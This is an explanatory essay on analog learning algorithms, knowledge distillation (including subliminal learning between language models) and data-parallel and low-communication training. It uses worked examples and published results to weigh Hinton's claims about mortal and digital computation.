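On easy problems, forward-forward does about as well as backpropagation. With four layers of 2,000 neurons, Gandhi and colleagues obtained an MNIST test error of 1.37 per cent, close to the 1.36 per cent that Hinton had reported. Their backpropagation network reached 1.16 per cent and took 20 passes through the data instead of 63. When they classified IMDb film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, forward-forward did slightly better, with an error of 15.14 per cent against 15.3. But the words had already gone through Word2Vec, a separate program that turns each word into a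 list of numbers reflecting its use, so much of the learning about language had happened before the comparison began.

In the replication, the forward-forward network's weights ranged from −14.4 to 18.2, compared with −0.67 to 0.43 for the network trained with backpropagation. Weights this large could be hard to build into analog chips, because physical components can represent only a limited range of values.

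The gap is much wider on harder tasks. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) tested several versions on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, using image networks of 18 to 56 layers. Versions that train on goodness scores misclassified 58 to 69 per cent of the test images, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for backpropagation.

Wu and colleagues also trained language models on web text and measured their perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. With 7 million weights, perplexity was 516 for forward-forward and 138 for backpropagation. With 124 million weights and more training text, it was 258 for forward-forward and 28 for backpropagation. Forward-forward had already reached 256 with 51 million weights, so the last increase in scale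 did not lower its perplexity.

#### Why the gap widens

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, all the layers learn at the same time, so each has to adjust to inputs that keep changing as the layers below it change. Second, deep layers come to respond to different inputs in almost the same way. Under backpropagation, if a layer makes a cat and a lorry look alike, the network gives wrong answers and the layer receives a different correction for each picture. A goodness score contains no information about what later layers need.

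They support both explanations with proofs, but the proofs rely on strong assumptions about the weights, and the one about changing inputs gives only an upper limit on the damage. A controlled experiment is more persuasive. The researchers divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between blocks. With twelve blocks of one layer, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 47 per cent. With a single block of twelve layers, still trained on a forward-forward objective, it was 21 per cent, and with ordinary backpropagation it was 14 per cent. Cutting the network into separate layers therefore accounts for about 26 of the 33 points between the twelve-block network and backpropagation. Ren and colleagues' ImageNet experiment had pointed to the same cause using a quite different method.

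#### The best recent versions

Newer versions do better by giving each layer more information. In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) drop the negative data and have each layer predict the correct label directly. Their goodness measure also records which features tend to occur together. The table gives test errors for this method and for the other comparisons above that used a single backpropagation baseline.

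| Task | Method | Test error (%) | Backpropagation (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Forward-forward | 1.37 | 1.16 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| IMDb reviews | Forward-forward | 15.14 | 15.3 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | Label-based forward-forward | 29.2 | 29.8 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories) | Label-based forward-forward | 49.7 | 45.8 | Jiang and colleagues |
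| ImageNet-100 (larger photographs, 100 categories) | Label-based forward-forward | 27.0 | 12.4 | Jiang and colleagues |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Activity perturbation with local errors | 58.4 | 36.8 | Ren and colleagues |

The CIFAR-100 result is impressive, since earlier versions had trailed well behind on that task. But on ImageNet-100, which has the same number of categories but larger photographs, the new method makes more than twice as many mistakes as backpropagation. Jiang and colleagues narrowed that gap to 3.6 points by using backpropagation inside blocks of four layers, which again requires a model of the hardware within each block. They did not test the full ImageNet. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026), which collects published results, lists a test error of 74.3 per cent on the full ImageNet for a different variant trained from scratch.

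The same collection includes a self-contrastive version, which learns its features without labels and had a test error of only 19.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with three layers. Wu and colleagues list this version among those they tested, so their much deeper networks may partly explain the very poor results in their comparison. But large models rely on depth, so this does little to strengthen the case for forward-forward.

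### Versions for physical hardware

Most of these results come from simulations on ordinary digital computers, which don't provide the energy savings that motivated the learning procedure. Jaiswal and colleagues designed a version for p-bits, devices based on unstable magnets that output 0 or 1 at random, with a probability set by the input voltage. When neurons output only 0 or 1, multiplying an output by a weight means either adding the weight or skipping it, which takes very little energy. Using only two values may also limit the noise that builds up as signals pass through an analog circuit.

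Jaiswal and colleagues represented each neuron by up to seven p-bits, because a single random bit carries little information. With seven, the test error was 0.7 per cent on MNIST, 10.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 27.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. With only one, the CIFAR-10 error was 46.5 per cent. They estimate that the method would use between a tenth and a hundredth of the energy of standard training, but they ran it in software and calculated the saving for a digital chip that nobody had yet built. They put the loss of accuracy from using forward-forward methods instead of backpropagation on CIFAR-10 at 10 to 20 percentage points. That might be acceptable in a household appliance that talks, but not in a system meant to compete with the best digital models.

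Researchers have run some experiments with real devices. In 2023 Ilker Oguz and colleagues used forward-forward to train an optical network in which light travelling through a fibre did part of the computation. The experiment showed that the method can work around a physical process that is hard to describe mathematically, although the network had relatively few trainable weights.

### Getting a gradient from the device itself

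Forward-forward avoids the backward pass by not computing the gradient of the network's overall error. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, is meant to obtain that gradient from the physical behavior of the system. It applies to systems that settle into a state of lowest energy, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Some electrical circuits settle in a similar way.

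The circuit first settles with only the input applied. The trainer then pulls the output slightly towards the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again. The pull spreads through the connections and shifts every neuron's activity a little. Each connection's weight then changes according to how the pull changed the activities at its two ends.

If a single connection has a weight of 0.5, an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1, its output settles at 0.5 and the true gradient has a size of 0.5. Pulling the output toward the correct answer with a strength of 0.1 moves it to about 0.545, and dividing that movement by the strength gives a gradient estimate of about 0.45. With a strength of 0.01, the estimate is about 0.495. A weaker pull gives a more accurate estimate, but it also moves the output less, and a smaller movement is harder to detect on a noisy chip.

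In simulation, networks trained with equilibrium propagation have reached a test error of about 12 per cent on CIFAR-10, close to what the same networks achieve with backpropagation. Physical demonstrations are far smaller. For example, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have built electrical networks that use a closely related rule to learn simple tasks with a few dozen adjustable components.

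Physics-aware training still uses a digital computer. The device does the forward pass, and the computer does the backward pass with an approximate model of the device. On the second bird-detector chip, the computer would start from the measured output of 0.17, not the 0.10 that its model predicts. It would still calculate −0.415 instead of −0.457 for neuron A, but that has the right sign and is close enough to help. Training would continue until the chip's real output was right. If training took place entirely in simulation, the weights would suit the model instead of the chip. Oripov and colleagues note that such mismatches can reduce accuracy when engineers transfer simulated weights to real devices.

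In 2022, Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues demonstrated physics-aware training on an optical system, an electronic circuit and a metal plate vibrated by a loudspeaker. All three learned to classify handwritten digits, even the plate, which nobody designed for computing. But the method needs a fairly good model of each device, and a digital computer for as long as learning continues, so it suits devices trained in a factory better than cheap chips that have to learn by themselves in people's homes.

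### Huszár's objection

These results fit Hinton's concession that backpropagation scales better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. His argument would be stronger if analog learners could never catch up, but Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, objects that failing to find an algorithm does not show that none exists.

He is right, although a failed search is still some evidence that no good analog algorithm exists. To use invented figures, suppose someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that one exists, and a 40 per cent chance that researchers would have found it by now if it did. Their failure should lower the first figure to about 38 per cent. The result depends mainly on how thorough the search has been, and so far the search has been rather narrow. Far more people have worked on improving backpropagation, on chips that suit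 it, than on replacing it. Many of the failed attempts also train parts of a network towards separate goals, a weakness that equilibrium propagation does not have.

A proof that analog learning must fall short would have to cover every procedure that the hardware could run. Wu and colleagues' theorems cover only the forward-forward family, under particular assumptions. Complete impossibility is already unlikely, because weight perturbation, with small enough changes and enough trials, gives the same gradient as backpropagation without any model of the device. It is not yet known whether any procedure can get a usable gradient quickly and efficiently in a very large network.

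Brains show that mortal hardware can learn language and vision, but nobody knows what procedure brains use or whether it learns as much from each example as backpropagation does. That comparison also depends on how many connections brains and models have.

No other method has come close to backpropagation on digital hardware for training large networks. This is a good reason to expect digital systems to stay ahead for some years, but it does not show that analog learners can never match backpropagation. Huszár's objection is less effective against Hinton's point about copying, because a better analog learning procedure would not by itself make the weights portable.

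## Distillation as teaching by imitation

An analog learner's weights suit only the hardware they were learned on, so nobody can transfer them to a replacement when it breaks. But in a method called distillation, researchers can record the machine's answers while it still works and train another machine to give the same ones. They call the first machine's network the teacher and the second's the student, and they don't need to know what is inside either one.

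The bird detector described earlier shows why distillation takes many examples. For its photograph, neuron A is 0.8, neuron B is 0.6 and the output is 0.10. Suppose a student chip has the same neurons and only has to learn the strengths of the last two connections. The teacher's strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 would give 0.10, but so would 0.125 and 0. A second photograph, with pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, rules out the wrong pair, because the teacher's output is then 0.15 and the mistaken student's is still 0.10. Two photographs can determine two strengths, but a network with billions of connections needs a vast number of examples. Even then, the student may behave differently from the teacher on inputs that weren't among the examples.

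### Distillation with softened probabilities

Hinton worked on distillation for digital networks years before he wrote about mortal computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to compress large models into small ones that a company could afford to run for many users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a group of models into one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean thought the habit of equating a network's knowledge with its weights had kept other researchers from pursuing the idea, and they proposed thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can reproduce with quite different weights.

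The 2015 definition of knowledge fits awkwardly with the word "mortal", because under it some of a machine's knowledge outlasts its hardware if a student has already learned to reproduce it. How much survives depends on how good the distillation was.

A network that classifies pictures first calculates a score for each category and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a category = e^(its score / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score / T) over all categories

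T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The 2015 paper uses the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck and even less likely to mistake for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores are 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

| Category | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 4 |
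|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

(The middle column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) An ordinary label for this photograph would be only "BMW". The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot. At temperature 1 the truck is about seven times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are so small that they have little effect on training. At temperature 4 the truck is only 1.6 times as probable, but the difference between the two probabilities is large enough to learn from.

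Suppose a student gives the BMW the right score but swaps the scores for truck and carrot. At temperature 1, its probability for the truck is only 0.04 too low, so training hardly corrects it. At temperature 4, the probability is 0.11 too low. The size of the correction is this gap divided by the temperature, but Hinton and colleagues multiply it by the square of the temperature so that a higher temperature doesn't weaken it relative to the correction from ordinary labels, when they train on those too. With this scaling, the correction to the truck's score is about 0.42, ten times what it was at temperature 1. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

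A very high temperature makes the student match all the teacher's scores equally closely, even the lowest ones, which may be mostly noise. Students with at least 300 neurons in each layer learned about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 neurons per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, apparently because such a small network does better if it ignores the lowest scores.

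### Learning a digit without seeing it

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST handwritten digits. The teacher network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and trained on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller student network, with two layers of 800 neurons, made 146 errors after ordinary training. When the researchers also trained the student to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. Distillation closed 91 per cent of the gap, although the student was never trained on shifted images.

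They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. This student made 206 errors, including 133 on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of those errors occurred because the bias for 3, a number the network adds to that digit's score for every image, was too low. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6 per cent of the threes right.

That percentage is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the value of 3.5 that gave the best results on the test images. But changing a single number cannot teach a network the shape of a 3, so the student must have learned it from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, which showed which 2s and 8s looked somewhat like 3s.

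Distillation can also reduce the number of examples a student needs. In a speech recognition experiment, the researchers trained a network on 3 per cent of the available recordings. It identified 44.5 per cent of the short slices of speech in the test when trained with ordinary labels, and 57.0 per cent when trained with the teacher's probabilities. The second result was close to the 58.9 per cent that the same network reached with all the recordings and ordinary labels. Imitation is therefore not always slow, but this student received a probability for each of 14,000 categories of speech sound for each slice, and its teacher had already learned from all the recordings.

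### Distillation in current language models

The same method applies to a language model because it chooses each next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed list. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) list three uses of distillation: compressing a large model, passing on a particular ability, and generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. They also distinguish soft distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, from hard distillation, in which it learns only from the tokens the teacher chose.

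Google used soft distillation for Gemma 3, a family of small models that it released in March 2025. For each token of training text, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 256 sampled candidates. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used hard distillation to train several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its R1 model. The smaller models were versions of Qwen and Llama, which other companies had built, so hard distillation does not require the teacher and student to have similar weights. Hadley and Gultepe write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that synthetic data is becoming central to training the most advanced models.

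### Subliminal learning

If the teacher and student started out as the same model, the student can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

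Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small version of Qwen. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved that if the teacher and student share their initial weights, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. In the bird detector, for example, the connection from A carries information about edges. In a network with different initial weights, the connection in the same position might carry information about brightness, so the same change of weight would have a different effect.

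Amjith and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 lists of numbers from each teacher. When asked what animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42 per cent of their answers, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. Students of a teacher that the researchers had told to hate cats still named a cat in 39 per cent, so they had picked up the topic but not the attitude. For other traits, the teacher's attitude did make a difference. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it, and in 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

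The numbers could contain a real clue. For example, a model that favors cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened any meaningful association, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that the effect depends largely on accidental quirks that the two copies share.

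The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that it depends mostly on those where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. In a related measurement for an owl-loving teacher, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens in each piece of text accounted, on average, for about 67 per cent of the trait's effect on token probabilities.

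Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes anything on. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a training method that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. In the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 98 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but in only 13 per cent when the prompt was empty. The original model's figure was 9 per cent. However, Nief and colleagues could not examine the training method behind the OpenAI results, which were the strongest and most consistent.

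These experiments suggest that when two systems start with different weights, one can learn from the other only what any capable learner could learn from the teacher's outputs. The MNIST student could learn the shape of a 3 because the teacher's probabilities contained information about shapes. Two mortal chips don't start with the same weights, so neither could pick up the other's preference for owls from a list of numbers. The same is presumably true of two people, whose brains grow from similar genetic plans but do not match connection by connection. Subliminal learning therefore gives identical digital models a way to share that brains lack, but it adds little to Hinton's argument because it is unreliable and has mostly passed on simple preferences.

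### Human teaching as distillation

Hinton thinks people teach each other by distillation too. In his 2023 abstract, he describes a younger analog computer that learns by mimicking an older one, and calls this "education". In his talks, he says that when someone hears a sentence, their brain changes its connection strengths to make them more likely to say the same thing.

Distillation is a good description of how a child picks up an accent. But people are limited to hard distillation, because a listener hears only the word the speaker chose and never learns how close the speaker came to choosing another. A digital student has an advantage because it can learn from thousands of probabilities at once.

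But people can put some of the missing information into words. A parent might tell a child that an animal is a fox, and that it looks like a dog but has a bushier tail. Softened probabilities contain this kind of information about similarity. The child benefits by understanding the sentence, and would gain little from becoming more likely to repeat it.

Ferenc Huszár makes a similar objection with the example of word pairs that have a fixed order. Someone who hears the rule for the order once can apply it to pairs they have never heard. English has many such pairs, including "zigzag", "tick-tock" and "flip-flop", in which the word with the short "i" comes first. A foreigner who learns this rule can guess that "flop-flip" is wrong, and can even put two invented words in order. If there were a thousand such pairs, a learner who simply copied other speakers would have to hear each of them. One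 sentence could settle nearly all of them. (Native speakers are a poor test, because they already follow the rule without knowing it.)

Huszár's example shows that the length of a sentence is a poor measure of how much someone learns from it. A short sentence carries little information, but it can change many of the listener's responses if the listener already knows enough to apply it. Hinton's comparison between sentences and exchanges of weights may therefore understate how much people learn from each other.

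Hinton could reply that imitation also leads to generalisation, since his MNIST student recognised a digit it had never seen. A listener whose brain changed enough to produce the rule unprompted might also start to follow it. Language models sometimes generalise widely from narrow training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on outdated 19th-century bird names sometimes behaved as if it were still the 19th century. But this took many examples, not one sentence. Models can also generalise surprisingly little. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" generally could not work out that B is A.

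Distillation is an incomplete account of human teaching. It describes what the student tries to match but leaves out what the student infers, and inference is the main reason a single sentence is useful.

### Lasting learning from one instruction

Digital models can learn from sentences too, so Huszár's objection matters most if people are better at it. Current language models can follow a rule after reading it once, as long as it stays in their context, the text they process to produce an answer. But reading the rule doesn't change their weights, so they don't retain it in a new conversation.

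People may also hold a new rule in a temporary form at first. In his 2022 interview on Theory and Practice, Hinton said the brain's connections adapt at many speeds, and that fast-changing weights could act as a temporary memory. He thought researchers had hardly explored this in artificial networks.

Chatbot software can make instructions last by saving a note of what a user said and inserting it into later conversations. This may be enough for a spelling preference or a rule about word order. But the model has to process the note again every time, and many notes take up space in its context.

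Putting the instruction into the weights is harder. One method is to give a model the instruction, collect its answers, and then train the same model to give those answers without the instruction. The subliminal learning experiments are a strange example, in which a few sentences about loving cats become a change in the weights. They needed a lot of data, from 10,000 lists of numbers in Nief and colleagues' experiments to 100,000 in Amjith and colleagues'. Those figures are an unfair measure of the method's efficiency, because the researchers deliberately removed everything relevant to the instruction from the answers.

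Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried a more practical version in 2025. They trained a model on a short passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. Training on the passage alone raised the share of correct answers from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. The researchers also trained the model to get better at writing out useful implications of a passage. When it trained on those implications along with the passage, the share rose to 47 per cent. But as the model learned new passages, it tended to forget earlier ones.

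Current models can therefore retain what they learn from one instruction, but only with saved notes or extra training, and the extra training does not yet work very well. People still seem better at absorbing a rule into what they already know. Their advantage is smaller than Huszár's example suggests, though, because people also forget much of what they hear only once, and teachers often have to repeat themselves.

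## Weight sharing among identical digital copies

Two machines with different weights can learn from each other only by imitation or instruction. Identical copies of a digital model can share what they learn more quickly by averaging the changes they make to each connection, which works because a given connection does the same job in every copy. In his abstract for the MIT talk, Hinton gave this as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini "can learn thousands of times more than any one person". Engineers call the method data-parallel training and use it for nearly all large models.

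### Data-parallel training step by step

Every copy starts with the same weights. Software divides a batch of training examples equally among the copies, and each copy runs backpropagation on its share to get a gradient. The copies exchange their gradients over a network and average them. Each copy then changes its weights by the same fraction of that average, so the copies still match and can start on the next batch.

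Suppose there are two copies of the bird detector. The first gets the original photograph of a bird, with pixels of 1.0 and 0.2. The second gets a photograph without a bird, with pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, so it should output 0 but outputs 0.15. To keep the example short, only the two weights into the output will change, again by a tenth of the gradient.

| | Weight from A | Weight from B |
|---|---|---|
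| Before the step, in both copies | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| Gradient from copy 1 | −0.72 | −0.54 |
| Gradient from copy 2 | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| Average gradient | −0.30 | −0.233 |
| After the step, in both copies | 0.530 | −0.477 |

The first photograph is a reason to raise the weight from A, and the second is a weaker reason to lower it, so the weight goes up a little. The error on the first photograph falls from 0.405 to 0.372, while the error on the second rises from 0.011 to 0.017. The mean error falls from 0.208 to 0.194. Hinton called the procedure "very democratic" in a podcast interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

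With many copies, sending every gradient to one machine for averaging would overload that machine. A common solution is to arrange the copies in a ring, where each passes pieces of a running total to its neighbour. For every batch, each copy then sends about twice as much data as its gradient contains, however many copies there are.

### Why averaging gives the right gradient

Let gᵢ(w) be the gradient for example i when the network has weights w, and suppose that a batch has 2n examples. Copy 1 takes the first n and copy 2 takes the rest. Their gradients are:

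G₁ = (g₁(w) + … + gₙ(w)) / n

G₂ = (gₙ₊₁(w) + … + g₂ₙ(w)) / n

The average of the two is:

(G₁ + G₂) / 2 = (g₁(w) + … + g₂ₙ(w)) / 2n

The right-hand side is the gradient that a single copy would compute from all 2n examples. The same holds for any number of copies with equal shares of the data, and for unequal shares if each copy's gradient is weighted in proportion to its share.

Every term in the sum uses the same weights, w. If copy 2 had different weights, v, half the terms would measure how the error changes near w and the other half how it changes near v. Their average would not, in general, be the right gradient for either copy.

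The copies could also change their weights first and average the weights afterwards. The weight from A would become 0.572 in copy 1 and 0.488 in copy 2, which again average to 0.530. The two methods match exactly for one plain gradient step. After several steps without contact, the copies compute gradients from slightly different weights, and only experiments can show how far apart they can drift before averaging stops working.

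### Averaging networks that do not match

A very small network shows how badly averaging can fail. The function |x| removes the minus sign from negative numbers and leaves other numbers alone. A network with two intermediate neurons can compute it as

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

where relu is the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. The first neuron has an input weight of 1 and the second has an input weight of −1. If x is 3, the neurons are 3 and 0. If x is −3, they are 0 and 3. The output is 3 in both cases.

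Swapping the two neurons gives the first an input weight of −1 and the second an input weight of 1, and the network's output stays the same for every x. But averaging the input weights of the original and swapped networks gives (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 for the first neuron, and likewise 0 for the second. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every x, which is wrong unless x is 0, even though both networks are always right.

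Ten neurons can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and a layer in a large model has thousands of neurons. Two networks that start from different random weights are therefore very unlikely to end up with matching neurons in the same positions, even if they learn the same features.

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google tested this on the MNIST digits in 2016. They trained pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged the weights of each pair. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The networks exchanged nothing during training, so a shared starting point was enough to keep their neurons matched.

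Researchers can sometimes match the neurons of two networks that were trained separately. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues at the University of Washington reordered the neurons of one image network to line up with those of another, and could then average the two networks' weights with almost no loss in performance on CIFAR-10. This worked only when both networks had the same design and very wide layers. Two brains are wired differently, so reordering the neurons of one would not make it match the other.

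### Bits in a sentence and bits in an exchange

Hinton measures the advantage of digital copies in bits. He estimates that a sentence contains about 100 bits, or a few hundred at most, while copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", as he said in an interview excerpted by CEOInterviews. At 100 bits per sentence, the copies exchange ten billion times as much. Hinton has said in interviews that digital models are billions of times better than people at sharing information, but the abstract of his June 2025 Bristol lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, says "millions of times more efficient". These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so neither can be a careful estimate.

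The figure of 100 bits for a sentence is consistent with measurements of speech. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared recordings of 170 people reading the same texts aloud in 17 languages, and estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average. Some languages pack more information into each syllable, but their speakers tend to produce fewer syllables per second. At that rate, 100 bits takes about 2.6 seconds, long enough for a short sentence.

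The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Coupé and colleagues assumed that a listener predicts each syllable only from the one before. A listener who follows the whole conversation can predict more and so receives less new information. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that printed English contains about one bit per letter. At that rate, a 15-word sentence of about 80 characters, including spaces, contains about 80 bits.

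Hinton has also said that people communicate at just a few bits per second. That is too low for speech, though it is near the ten bits per second that Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 for human behaviour in general, including typing and playing video games. The correction makes little difference to his comparison, because a person speaking at 39 bits per second would still need about 800 years of nonstop talking to convey a trillion bits.

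### What the exchanged bits contain

The digital half of the comparison is much weaker, because the number of bits that copies send measures knowledge only if most of those bits contain something new. The following arithmetic suggests that very few do, although it comes from no published source and uses round figures for a hypothetical model.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each number in its gradient with 16 bits, a common choice. The gradient is then 16 trillion bits long. If the batch contains 4 million tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷), each token takes 17 bits to specify, and the whole batch takes at most 4 million × 17 = 68 million bits. The gradient is about 235,000 times as long as the text it came from.

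The gradient cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself. The limit of 68 million bits is generous, because a partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next. If about 3 bits per token remain unpredictable, the batch contains only 12 million bits of new information. The mismatch is greater for an individual copy. If a thousand copies divide the batch equally, each one reads 68,000 bits of text and sends out at least 16 trillion bits.

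Engineers could instead send all 4 million tokens of text to every copy. Each copy would compute the complete gradient and end the step with the same weights as it would with averaging. But a thousand copies would be no faster than one, because each would do all the work. Computing a gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 24 quintillion for this batch, and averaging lets each copy do a thousandth of them.

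The copies therefore share the results of computation, and the number of bits they send does not measure how much knowledge they gain. A student who copies a friend's worked answers saves a lot of effort, but the answers contain no facts beyond those in the questions and the textbook.

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If this holds for much larger models, one with a trillion weights can store about 3.6 trillion bits, less than a quarter of what each copy sends for a single batch. Training a large model takes many batches.

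### A fairer measure of the advantage

Reading speed is a better basis for comparison, because people and models can read the same text. Meta published unusually full details of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024. It trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, using up to 16,384 chips. In one of the main arrangements, these chips held 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 chips. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days on all the chips, so the copies together read about 2.3 million tokens per second. A person who reads 250 words a minute reads five or six tokens per second, so the copies together were about 400,000 times as fast.

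This is far less than ten billion but still an enormous advantage, and most of Hinton's argument holds with the smaller number. Without sharing, a single copy on 128 chips would have needed more than 27 years to process the same text.

Hinton's claim that chatbots learn thousands of times more than one person is also reasonable if it refers to how much they read. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for sixty years takes in about 660 million words. Llama's training text was equivalent to nearly 12 trillion words, about 18,000 times as many. This comparison does not show how much a person or a model learns from each word, or whether learning faster makes a system more intelligent.

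Adding more copies eventually brings diminishing returns. All the copies compute their gradients from the same weights, so once a batch is large enough to show which way the weights should move, further examples mostly repeat the same information. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of training steps roughly follows this formula:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

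The critical batch size depends on the task and tends to grow during training. When the batch is much smaller than the critical size, doubling the number of copies nearly halves the number of steps. When the batch equals the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. Using ten times as many copies from there makes the batch ten times as large and reduces the steps to 1.1 times the minimum, so training is less than twice as fast with ten times the hardware.

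### Exchanging weights less often

Data-parallel training needs a very fast network because the copies exchange gradients for every batch. Sending 16 trillion bits over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly four and a half hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let copies train for longer between exchanges.

McMahan and colleagues' averaging experiment was part of the research that introduced federated averaging, a method for training a model on people's phones without collecting their data. A server sends the model's weights to a group of phones. Each phone takes several training steps on its own data and sends back its new weights, which the server averages. In their tests, this needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients after every step.

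In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models in a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each copy of the model trains alone for 500 steps. Software then averages the changes in the copies' weights since their shared starting point. It treats this average as a gradient and applies it with momentum, so that part of each update carries over into the next. Every copy then continues from the resulting weights.

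The DiLoCo paper reports tests on a model with 150 million weights. The training text was grouped by similarity, and each of the eight copies trained on a different group. The table compares the results by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Method | Exchanges | Relative training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | None | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, conventional data-parallel training | Every step | 1 | 15.30 |
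| Eight copies, DiLoCo | Every 500 steps | 1 | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | None | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than conventional data-parallel training even though its copies communicated 500 times less, so the number of bits exchanged is not a good measure of the knowledge shared.

The last row of the table shows that a single copy taking eight times as many steps learned more than eight copies working in parallel, although it processed the same amount of text, because each of its steps could build on the one before. The eight DiLoCo copies achieved about 80 per cent of the single copy's improvement in an eighth of the time.

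Later versions reduce communication further. In January 2025, Douillard and colleagues described Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanges one part of the network at a time while the copies continue to train, and uses 4 bits for each number. They reported that it cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold for models with billions of weights, with little effect on quality. SparseLoCo, which Amir Sarfi and colleagues introduced later that year, sends only the largest 1 to 3 per cent of the changes and uses 2 bits for each.

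### Training runs across distant sites

The largest companies still have the resources to exchange gradients at every step. Google reported in 2025 that it trained its Gemini 2.5 models this way, on groups of 8,960 chips in several data centres. Its private network was fast enough to connect them.

Other organisations have trained models over much slower links. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. In March 2026, the developers of SparseLoCo reported training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave the run. In April 2026, Google DeepMind described Decoupled DiLoCo, a version in which the rest of the system can keep running when one group of chips fails. The company used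 it to train a model with 12 billion weights in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

These experiments show that copies can combine what they learn without being in the same building or in constant contact. But the experiments are small compared with the biggest training runs. Covenant-72B took about an eightieth of the computation Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

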